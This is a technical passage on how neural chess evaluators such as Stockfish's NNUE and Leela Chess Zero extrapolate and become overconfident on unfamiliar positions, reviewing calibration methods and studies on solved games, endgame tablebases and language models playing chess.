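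Stockfish 14 added a path around the hidden layers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it sends some first-layer outputs directly to the final score "for better learning of unbalanced material configurations". These outputs work like a table with a value for each piece on each square, given the king's square, and so programmers call them the piece-square term:

score = hidden layers + ½ (P_own − P_opp)

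P_own is the sum of the table entries for the side to move, with its own pieces counting for it and the enemy's against it. P_opp is the same sum from the opponent's side. These sums are not clipped, so each extra queen adds to the score, as in Shannon's formula. AlphaZero-style value heads have no such term, and chess programmers disagree about how well Leela's networks generalise to large advantages.

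The piece-square term also shows how much initial weights can matter. Stockfish's trainer starts the table from preset piece values instead of random numbers, so the table can still count material when the king reaches a square it never occupied in the training data.

The same version of Stockfish divided the later layers into eight sub-networks and gave each its own piece-square output. The engine chooses one by subtracting one from the number of pieces on the board, dividing by four and rounding down. This division can create another coverage gap. A full set of 16 pieces against a lone king makes 17, so the engine uses the sub-network for 17 to 20 pieces. In ordinary games, most positions with that many pieces have eight to ten on each side. Large advantages could therefore be rare in that sub-network's training data even if they are common in the data as a whole. A later version of the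 trainer partly offsets this by sharing part of one layer's weights across all eight sub-networks, much as the virtual inputs share weights across king squares.

### From +3 to +9

The one-input evaluator from the start of this section can now get an answer under each behaviour. Its labels are equal to x and spread evenly between −3 and +3. The question is what it returns for a lead of nine pawns:

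| Behaviour | What fits the training data | Output at +9 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weight | A separate input for each difference, with the +9 weight still near zero | about 0 |
| Straight line | max(0, x) − max(0, −x) | 9 |
| Fallback to the average | Any good fit, with mean label 0 | about 0 |
| Clipped units | 3 clip(x/3) − 3 clip(−x/3) | 3 |
| Clipped units and a piece-square term, half each | Half the clipped formula plus x/2 | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 |

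Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, so the fallback row applies to a full board that differs as a whole from the training data rather than to a single number.

The figures for clipped units are not unique either. The formula fits the data equally well with each 3 replaced by a 5, and it then gives 5 at +9. In the last row, the output depends on how much of the material value training has assigned to the piece-square term. It is 9 if the term carries all of that value and 3 if it carries none. Training loss is zero in every case. Starting the piece-square table at sensible piece values should favour the higher output, because training is then unlikely to move much of that value into the hidden layers.

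The straight line gives the best answer here only because material roughly adds up, and the network would continue it even if the true function curved. If the labels were win rates instead of pawns, Lombardo's conversion would give about 27% at −3 and 73% at +3, with nearly a straight line in between. Continuing that line to +9 gives about 120%. Lombardo's network avoids this by producing a score first and then converting it to a win rate, so +9 becomes about 95%.

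The material sum can be a poor guide to the result even when it is measured in pawns. By Shannon's values, a player with a king and three dark-squared bishops, two of them promoted pawns, is nine pawns ahead of a bare king. The position is a draw, because the bishops can never attack a light square and so checkmate is impossible. A straight-line evaluator returns 9, while one that falls back to the average returns 0, which is correct only by luck.

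## Why the wrong value looks certain

The straight-line evaluator's score of +9 for the drawn position with three bishops looks even worse as a win probability, because the conversion turns any large score into near certainty.

### From a score to a probability

A network that outputs a probability usually computes an unbounded score z first, called a logit. With two possible outcomes, a sigmoid function converts it:

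σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Lombardo's win-rate formula is also a sigmoid, with the score shifted and rescaled.

Suppose an evaluator's training data stop at a lead of three pawns, where z is 2 and the win probability is 88%. If z keeps rising linearly with the lead, a twelve-pawn lead gives z = 8 and a probability of 99.97%. Quadrupling the lead cuts the implied chance of not winning by a factor of more than 350. Most twelve-pawn leads win, so the high probability is often right. But the three bishops, nine pawns ahead, get z = 6 and 99.8%, although the position is a draw and should get 50%.

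With more than two outcomes, the network computes one score for each and applies a softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Multiplying all the scores by four has much the same effect as before:

| Scores for win, draw, loss | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 8, 4, 0 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% |

The sigmoid's only input is the score, so a score of 8 gives 0.9997 whether or not the training data contained similar positions. Outside the training data, an evaluator is more likely to produce a score that high if its score keeps growing in a straight line than if its clipped units level off or it falls back to the average, which gives about 0.5.

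Training can also push scores up on familiar positions. For a position labelled as a win, the usual loss, −log σ(z), falls from 0.127 at z = 2 to 0.018 at z = 4 and keeps falling as z rises. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Mixed results limit this, because a confident score is heavily penalised when the favoured side loses, but adjudication can remove those defeats from the data.

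### Certainty far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that high confidence is unavoidable for almost any ReLU classifier if the input is large enough. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions. In region r, its class scores are

f(x) = V_r x + a_r

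where V_r has one row for each class. The theorem requires that no V_r has two identical rows, which would mean that two classes' scores always rise and fall together in that region. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α at which the softmax gives some class a probability of at least 1 − ε for the input αx. As α grows, that probability tends to 1. The result also covers leaky ReLU units, convolutional and residual layers, and average or max pooling.

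As α grows, αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. A straight path cannot re-enter a convex region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the path stays in one region. There, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is that class's row. Because the rows differ, for almost every x one class's score has the largest slope. Its lead over each other class eventually grows in proportion to α, and the softmax turns that lead into a probability near 1.

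The proof does not use the labels, so the winning class may be unrelated to the correct answer. The training data matter only because any finite dataset lies within some distance of the origin. Dividing all the scores by a constant only moves the same confidence farther from the origin.

The architecture affects this confidence. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so far from those examples all the scores approach zero and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

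### Unfamiliar boards are not far away

No chess position can be arbitrarily far from the origin. In the basic NNUE encoding, each piece switches one input from 0 to 1, so the input vector for a board with n pieces has length √n. The starting position has length √32, or 5.7. A full army against a lone king has length √17, or 4.1, so by the theorem's measure it is closer to the origin than the starting position. Moving a king from g1 to f6 does not change the length. Multiplying the input vector by four does not produce a legal position, because it would put four copies of each piece on its square.

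The theorem therefore neither proves nor rules out that an evaluator will be overconfident about an actual board. Because there are finitely many boards, the score has a maximum and the probability never quite reaches 1, but a score of 8 already gives a probability of 0.9997.

Pixel values have the same kind of limit, since they lie between 0 and 1, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. They trained networks on four image datasets and multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for handwritten digits to 28.1 for house numbers. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the networks were still over 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the images. These images are extreme, though. Multiplying by 28.1 and clipping would set about 96% of the pixel values to their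 maximum.

Less extreme images gave milder results. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. This drop is consistent with the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found, but an even split between the ten classes would give 10%, so the drift can lower confidence and still leave it much too high.

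### Calibration on familiar and shifted data

Researchers usually measure overconfidence with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose that 900 predictions have an average confidence of 99% and 98% of them are right, while another 100 have an average confidence of 70% and only half are right. The ECE is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percentage points, although the worst bin is off by 20.

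An evaluator can have a low ECE without being useful. If half the games are wins, an evaluator that outputs 50% for every position has an ECE of zero. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, so many researchers also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

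Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer, larger networks were often less well calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 points, against 4.9 for an older five-layer design. Temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number T, reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3 points. T is chosen to minimise the loss on labelled examples held back from training, so the method assumes that these examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

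A single T cannot correct the probability for an unfamiliar position without also changing the probabilities for familiar ones. With T = 4, a false score of 8 becomes 2, which lowers its probability to 88%. But a familiar score of 2 becomes 0.5, and its probability falls from 88% to 62%. If 88% was right for the familiar positions, a developer choosing T on held-out data of the same kind would not choose 4.

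Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when the distribution changes. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. In a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks, they replaced some of the categories with random ones. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, with the median and upper quartile taken over the altered versions of each dataset:

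| Dataset | Plain, median | Temperature scaling, median | Plain, upper quartile | Temperature scaling, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 28.8 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of photograph) | 10.2 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

The correction still helped on photographs, but it left large errors under the stronger distortions. It made calibration worse on advertisements. Averaging several separately trained networks generally performed best. The networks tested are now old, and the distorted photographs still belonged to the original classes, so the shift was in one respect milder than a shift to a kind of position missing from training.

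### Current models and judges

Developers also use language models as learned evaluators, for example to decide which of two answers is better. These models usually write their confidence as a number in reply to a prompt. That number does not come directly from a sigmoid, so it can be wrong for different reasons than a sigmoid output.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one subtly wrong answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence ranged from 11.8 points for Qwen3-235B to 74.2 for Mistral-Nemo, with GPT-4o at 39.3. Six models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so unusable or inconsistent replies may have contributed to the largest calibration errors.

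Some models tested in 2026 did much better, though they were answering questions rather than judging answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that on a chemistry test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 83.8% and was right 83.8% of the time, with an ECE of 2.7 points. Many of the other 11 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale.

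Good calibration on one test does not guarantee it on another. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, 0.103. The Gemini model was also the most accurate, which helps its Brier score. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing with 25% confidence. On a task about filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 12 points for Gemini 3.1, but in one confidence bin the model's confidence and accuracy differed by 75 points.

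Later models were still sometimes overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident but about 82% accurate on a question-answering test. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. The best models can now match confidence to accuracy on some kinds of question. Because the studies use different tests, they do not show how fast calibration has improved or whether it has improved on unfamiliar questions.

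Open mathematical conjectures closely resemble positions missing from the training data, since the data cannot contain their solutions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed those that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, leaving 87. The model's average forecast of success was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

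The forecasts still contained some information. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, and the model solved three of the eight problems to which it gave an 80–89% chance. Unless a model is calibrated at every level, asking it for problems with forecasts above 50% tends to select those whose chances it overestimated. The gap between forecasts and results might therefore be smaller on problems that somebody else chose.

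Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. They used eight small judges and eight tasks, from arithmetic to summarisation, which gave 448 combinations of judge, original task and new task. Temperature scaling fitted on the original task usually helped, but gave a worse Brier score than no correction in 13% of cases. Platt scaling, which also shifts the scores, gave a worse Brier score in 34%. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled examples from the new task reduced temperature scaling's failures to 9%. Each task had only 40 examples, so the results for single combinations are noisy.

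They also prove that some labels or assumptions about the new task are necessary. Suppose two possible worlds have the same training data and the same new, unlabelled input, but the answer is correct 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method has to output the same probability in both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. In a board game, the rules fix the correct value, so a developer can sometimes compute the missing labels. Without those labels, no adjustment of the output can distinguish a fortress from a won position if the two look equally plausible from the data.

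### Two kinds of uncertainty

A win probability below 100% can have two causes. Players make mistakes, so the same position may lead to a win in one game and a loss in the next, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The evaluator may also have too little data to determine the win rate, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

Let θ be the true win rate from a position, leaving draws aside. If θ is unknown, the evaluator's uncertainty about it can take the form of a probability distribution. The right forecast for the next game is the average of θ, here called m. The variance of the result then splits into two parts:

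m(1 − m) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is uncertainty about the win rate. The left side depends only on m, so the forecast fixes their sum but not how it divides. In each row below, the forecast is 80%:

| Possible win rates | Outcome term | Win-rate term | Forecast after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 80% |
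| Anything from 0 to 100%, with density 4θ³ | 0.133 | 0.027 | 67% |
| 100% with probability 0.8, otherwise 0% | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |

A single win probability cannot distinguish the three cases. They are equivalent for a bet on one game, but they differ for a developer deciding which positions to label next, because one more result adds no information in the top row and removes all the uncertainty in the bottom one.

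If a forecast averages over all the win rates that the data allow, a value near 100% leaves little room for either kind of uncertainty. At m = 0.9997, the two terms add up to only 0.0003. An ordinary network does not average this way. It uses one set of weights, even when others would fit the training data just as well. If the earlier function x − c · max(0, x − 4) is used as a logit, the win probability at +9 is 99.99% for c = 0 and 27% for c = 2. Averaging the two equally gives 63%.

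### Averaging over the last layer

Averaging over every weight in a large network is expensive. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that averaging over the last layer's weights is enough to limit confidence far from the data. They replace those weights with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around their trained values μ. Its covariance Σ comes from the curvature of the loss, so a weight gets a large variance if changing it would hardly affect the fit. If φ is the list of values entering the last layer, the averaged probability is approximately σ(z), with

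z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The numerator is the network's original score, and φᵀΣφ is the variance of that score. As φ grows, the numerator and the square root eventually grow in proportion, so z levels off. Suppose the score is 2 at the edge of the data, with a variance of 1. The averaged probability is then 84%, compared with 88% from the original score alone. Four times as far out, the score is 8 and the variance is 16, which gives 95% instead of 99.97%. The averaged probability never exceeds about 96%, however far the input moves in that direction.

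The theorem gives a ceiling on confidence as the input grows without limit:

σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min) )

where λ_min is the smallest variance in any direction. This covers networks with two classes, and the ceiling can be close to 1 if the variance is small. It says nothing useful about unfamiliar positions near the training data.

In tests with two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues scaled noise images by 100. Plain networks had average confidences of 98.8% to 100%, and the last-layer method reduced these to between 50.6% and 67.5%. It also reduced confidence on ordinary test images, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% for handwritten digits. A larger variance lowers confidence everywhere, so the developer has to choose a compromise. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to help choose theirs, so the method had examples of unfamiliar inputs.

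With ten classes, the method worked on some datasets but not others. On noise scaled by 2,000, it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the digit network's confidence stayed at 99.9%. A version that averages over all layers, which needs more computation, reduced the digit network's confidence to 55.6%. On photographs of house numbers, which stay within the normal pixel range, the last-layer method reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%. Ovadia and colleagues had less success with two other last-layer methods. On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, those methods had median ECEs of 13.5 and 13.6 points, slightly worse than the plain network's 12.7.

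The formula never moves z across zero, so if a game evaluator favours the wrong side, the averaged version favours it too, only less strongly. The formula also treats every layer before the last as fixed, so if the first-layer weights for a king on f6 were never trained, it does not measure the resulting uncertainty. If the values that reach the last layer happen to match those of an ordinary won position, the averaged win probability will be as high as it is for that position.

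## Errors measured where the correct value is known

In a game small enough to solve, a computer can work out the result of every position under perfect play, and researchers can measure an evaluator's errors by comparing its outputs with those results. If they also count how often each position came up in training, they can check whether the errors are largest on the rarest positions. Chess is unsolved, so nobody can say exactly how wrong a win probability of 90% is in the middle of a game.

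### Perfect play with wrong values

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, made this comparison for an AlphaZero-style program. They trained it on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, 1.75 million games of a version on a 4×4 board, and 7.5 million games of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. They measured the error on a position with the same squared difference that AlphaZero's training reduces,

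e = (z − v)²

except that z is the result under perfect play instead of the result of one game. The error runs from 0 to 4. Because v stays between −1 and +1, a drawn position can't have an error above 1. An error above 1 therefore means that one side is winning and the network favours the other. For a position that is really won, the scale works out as follows:

| Error | Network's value | Implied expected score |
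|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2.36 | −0.54 | 23% |
| 2.63 | −0.62 | 19% |
| 3.5 | −0.87 | 6% |
| 4 | −1 | 0% |

An evaluator that returned 0 for every position would never have an error above 1.

The program soon played tic-tac-toe perfectly. The game has so few positions that Grupen and colleagues could then test the network on every legal one, and many of its values were badly wrong. The errors had one cluster above 1 and another above 3.5, where the network confidently scored wins as losses or losses as wins. Error was highest for positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. They report an average generalisation error of 1.44, which is worse than that of an evaluator that always returned 0, so the network was not simply scoring unfamiliar boards as even.

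A program can play perfectly with such values because good play avoids most of the positions it misjudges, and because its policy head often picks the winning move even when its value head predicts a loss. The training loss has a separate term for each head, and neither term requires the heads to agree.

Grupen and colleagues also measured the disagreement between the heads directly. They used a softmax to turn the values of the positions one move ahead into move probabilities, and computed how far the search's probabilities diverged from these. This measure is hard to interpret and is weaker evidence than the squared error, because a softmax of numbers between −1 and +1 is never very sharp. If one move out of ten wins and the rest lose, a softmax of perfect values gives the winning move only 45%, so a program that always plays it still appears to disagree with its own values.

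### Changing only the starting positions

Grupen and colleagues also trained a version of the tic-tac-toe program whose games began from random legal positions, so that it visited every position many times. The original program had errors above 3 on about 4% of positions, and this version had none. The network was therefore large enough to represent the correct values. Because the game and the learning method stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence that missing data caused the errors. The researchers note that random starts don't scale to much larger games.

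They could not check every position in the two larger games. Instead, they had the trained program play itself 100,000 times, always forcing the move to which its search gave the lowest probability. This led to positions that training had probably neglected. They collected the endgame positions with an error above 1:

| Game | Badly judged positions | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 |
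| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 |

In the 4×4 game, three separately trained networks all misjudged the collected positions, so one unlucky set of initial weights does not explain the errors. The error rate can't be calculated from the counts, because Grupen and colleagues do not give the total number of endgame positions that the forced moves reached. The mean errors are high partly because the researchers left out every position with an error of 1 or less. The link between error and rarity is also less direct than in tic-tac-toe, because it is inferred from how the researchers found the positions, not from a count of visits.

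### Adding symmetric copies

Their proposed repair uses the symmetry of the board. For each position that comes up in self-play, the program generates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies, reversing the result when the colours swap. It evaluates the copies, finds the one whose value differs most from the original's, and adds it to the data. In a second change, the program sometimes chooses its move using the value head alone, so that errors in the values affect which positions it visits.

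With both changes, the share of tic-tac-toe positions with an error above 3 fell to 0.6%, and the average generalisation error fell from 1.44 to 0.64. On the positions found by forcing unlikely moves, the mean error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in the 4×4 game and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four.

The last two figures are less impressive than they look. All of those positions are won or lost, so an evaluator that always returned 0 would have had an error of exactly 1, which is better than the repaired network's. The researchers also selected the positions because the original network failed on them, and almost any differently trained network would do somewhat better on such a set.

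Adding symmetric copies of training positions can't supply every missing kind of position either. Discs fall in Connect Four, so rotating the board breaks the rules, and only the left-right mirror and the colour swap remain. Chess has a similar restriction because pawns move in one direction. More importantly, the mirror image of a position with three extra queens also has three extra queens, so mirroring can't add such positions if self-play never produces them.

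### Rare positions and difficult positions

Rarely visited positions might simply be harder to judge. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked at Connect Four in a way that helps separate the two explanations. They ranked positions by how often AlphaZero-style programs reached them. The frequency of the position with rank n was roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

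with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. If α is 1, the 10,000th most common position comes up one ten-thousandth as often as the most common.

They then compared the networks' values with an exact solver's. The squared error tended to rise with rank, so the networks were worse on rarer positions. But the rarer positions mostly came late in the game, with fewer moves left to consider, and the solver's evaluation time fell exponentially with rank. If difficulty had caused the errors, one would expect them to fall with rank too. This isn't quite conclusive, because a position that is easy to solve by search may still be hard for a network to judge without it. Larger networks also had smaller errors on the same positions, so the amount of data isn't the only thing that affects the error.

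Errors follow a different pattern in Oware, a seed-sowing game. Players remove seeds from the board, so games converge on a small set of nearly empty positions, some of which are among the most common of all. For all but the largest networks, the error jumped by up to a factor of ten at the frequency rank where late positions began to dominate, although neighbouring ranks have similar frequencies. The largest networks judged late positions better but openings worse, and they also played worse. Neumann and Gros measured these errors against the results of the programs' own games, not against perfect play. The errors still suggest that counting visits to single positions is too crude a measure of coverage, and that the kind of position matters too.

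### Endgame tables

In chess, exact answers are known only near the end of the game, where endgame tablebases give the result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero on nine endgames with three or four pieces. They included every legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million after counting symmetric positions once.

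They counted a mistake whenever Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with a weak one that had received only 60 updates from random weights. Adding up the mistakes over all nine endgames gives:

| Network | Policy head alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

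More training and more search both removed most of the mistakes. With 400 simulations, the strong network played all the three-piece endgames perfectly.

These are errors in moves, so they do not measure the value head's overall accuracy, but a few examples include its outputs. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The value head gave the drawing move 0.91 on the scale from −1 to +1, and the search preferred that move until about 12,000 simulations. In another position, the policy head slightly favoured a winning pawn move, but the value head gave a drawing king move 0.15 and the pawn move 0.11. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations switched to the king move, so a small search made the choice worse. By 2,700 simulations, Leela had returned to the pawn move.

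A network that gives a drawn position a value of 0.91 may still have learned correctly from its data. A value head learns the expected result of self-play, and if the defenders in those games usually went wrong, 0.91 may have been close to the average result. Measuring error against perfect play therefore counts the players' mistakes as evaluation errors too.

Some of the mistakes seem to result from scarce data. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate, either in the winning line or after the wrong move in a drawn position. For the policy head alone, groups with fewer positions had higher error rates. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the policy head erred in about 2% of these, compared with about 0.15% of the wins.

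These counts come from the tables, not from Leela's training games. A table lists each position once, while those games may reach some positions thousands of times and others never. The researchers left counting self-play positions for future work. Without that count, these errors can't be tied to rarity in training, and the long wins in the smaller groups may just be harder to play.

### Leela and Stockfish on the same endgames

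Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines on 17 endgames with three to five pieces. They tested about 18.4 million positions, including a 1% sample of the five-piece ones. They set both engines to a rating of 2850, so the engines may not have been at full strength. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%.

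The averages hide large differences between endgames. These are the error rates in winning positions for four endgames against a king and pawn:

| Stronger side has | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Queen and rook | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Queen and bishop | 0.40% | 1.14% |
| Rook | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Bishop and knight | 4.34% | 3.36% |

Leela made mistakes about as often with a queen and rook as with a rook alone, although the first should be much easier to win. A shortage of such large advantages in its training data could produce this pattern, but Sadmine and colleagues couldn't test that because they had no counts of these positions in the data. Error rates also depend on the network and its settings. Their version of Leela made 173 mistakes in the 18,081 winning positions with a queen against a bare king, while the strong network in the earlier study made none.

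In endgames with a queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of Stockfish's mistakes, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. Its error rate was about 0.39% when the pawn was attacked and 0.08% otherwise. Training-data filters that keep only quiet positions could conceivably have caused this difference, because they remove many positions where a capture is available. But in six of the other seven endgames with a pawn, the pawn was attacked less often in Stockfish's mistakes than in the positions it played correctly, which is evidence against filtering as a general explanation.

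Sadmine and colleagues also ran both engines with a search of up to 400 nodes on four sets of four-piece positions. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the difference between them narrowed.

### Language models on unfamiliar boards

A chess engine's code generates the legal moves, so even a bad evaluator only has to choose among them. A language model writes its answer as text and may also misread the board or break a rule, which are not errors of evaluation. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) therefore scores invalid moves separately from wrong ones.

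Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, created a coverage gap on purpose. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's best move. From a dataset of about 528 million positions, they first removed some 2.5 million in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on boards like those, and on artificial ones with 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks against a bare king:

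| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model had learned more about the rules than about good moves on such boards. But the 2% agreement with Stockfish does not show that its moves were bad, because a large share of the moves may win with so many extra pieces. On a board with 80 legal moves, a random choice would match Stockfish's just over 1% of the time. On puzzles, which have a single clearly best move, agreement fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% on boards of the removed kinds, so the model handled some of those positions well. The model outputs moves, not values, so none of these figures measures evaluation error directly.

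Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six commercial language models to evaluate chess positions in centipawns. One test rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees, which doesn't change the correct value except where castling rights affect it. If a model's two scores for such a pair differ by more than 300 centipawns, at least one must be wrong by more than 150, even if nobody knows the true value. For each model, the two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

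Some of these were evaluation errors. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs, and in 352 of them the scores were more than 300 centipawns apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed a forced mate for at least one board in 274 pairs, although Stockfish had found none at the depth the researchers used. In other cases, the models failed to read the board. They declined to score 1,367 rotated positions, and in 1,324 of those refusals they called a legal position illegal or impossible. In 818, they said that one side had more than one king. They refused only 355 times when given the same positions before rotation.

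Left-right mirroring was much easier, and three models gave consistent scores to between 71% and 76% of pairs. The rotated boards were strange even before rotation, because Hu and colleagues made them by playing random moves and deleting the pawns. All but one of the models also answered without step-by-step reasoning.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked for moves instead of values. They used 500 common opening positions, 500 reached by ten random moves from each side, and 500 with the pieces placed at random. These are the shares of illegal moves at the models' lowest reasoning settings:

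| Model | Common openings | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

An output limit cut off 200 of Claude's answers on the boards with randomly placed pieces. Excluding truncated answers, its rate there was 54.3%. Check is a more serious confound because a player in check has few legal moves, and the side to move was in check on 54% of these boards but only 0.4% of the openings. Among positions without check, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with random placement, so check explains much but not all of the increase.

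When the researchers read GPT-5's moves in the notation that gives start and target squares, the share of illegal moves on boards with randomly placed pieces fell from 65% with minimal reasoning to 12.4% with moderate reasoning. The average loss from its legal moves fell from 537 centipawns to 186. On common openings, the average loss with moderate reasoning was 9 centipawns.

The companies do not publish their models' training data, so Pleiss and colleagues estimated familiarity from a database of master games. The boards with randomly placed pieces also had less material and more tactics than the openings, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Given two seconds per position, Leela had an average loss between 4 and 54 centipawns on each of the three sets. It made no illegal moves because its search considers only legal ones.

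## Unequal material in Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

Endgame tables stop at seven pieces, so they can't give the value of a nearly full board with a queen missing. The evidence about how Leela and Stockfish handle such boards consists of match results, the engines' change logs and reports from strong players who noticed strange moves. Most of it reflects the strength of a whole engine, including its search, so it gives only a rough idea of the evaluator's own errors.

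### Odd armies

In *Leela is more Chess-domain specific than regular Chess engines*, Laskos (2018) suspected that the shape of Leela's network made it weak with long-range pieces. The network used 3×3 filters, which combine each square only with its immediate neighbours, so information travels one square per layer. No part of the network can depend on both a rook on c1 and a queen on c8 before the fourth layer.

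To test this, Laskos removed the long-range pieces and gave each side a king, four knights and six pawns. Leela played at 0.3 seconds per move against conventional engines with hand-written evaluation. If long-range pieces were the main problem, Leela should have done better than usual, but it did 100 ± 30 Elo worse than against the same engines in ordinary chess. Laskos then gave each side two queens, three rooks and four pawns, and Leela did 300 ± 50 Elo worse.

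The knights-only result shows that the filters can't be the whole explanation. The two losses differ by about 200 Elo, which is too much to be chance and fits the idea that the filters handle queens and rooks badly. But a board with four queens, six rooks and few pawns is also full of tactics, and a fast alpha-beta search may have an advantage there at 0.3 seconds per move, regardless of the evaluator.

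Another participant in the discussion blamed the training data instead and was surprised that Leela had lost only 100 Elo with the knights. This participant thought Leela would need a network trained from scratch on such positions. A further reply pointed out that hand-written evaluators can have the same weakness. If a programmer assumes that a castled king always starts from the usual square, the engine will have trouble in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. Training a network of the same shape on the odd armies would have distinguished between the two explanations, but Laskos did not do this.

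Both sides had the same pieces in these tests, so the results are about unfamiliar armies and not about one side being far ahead.

### Blunders at knight odds

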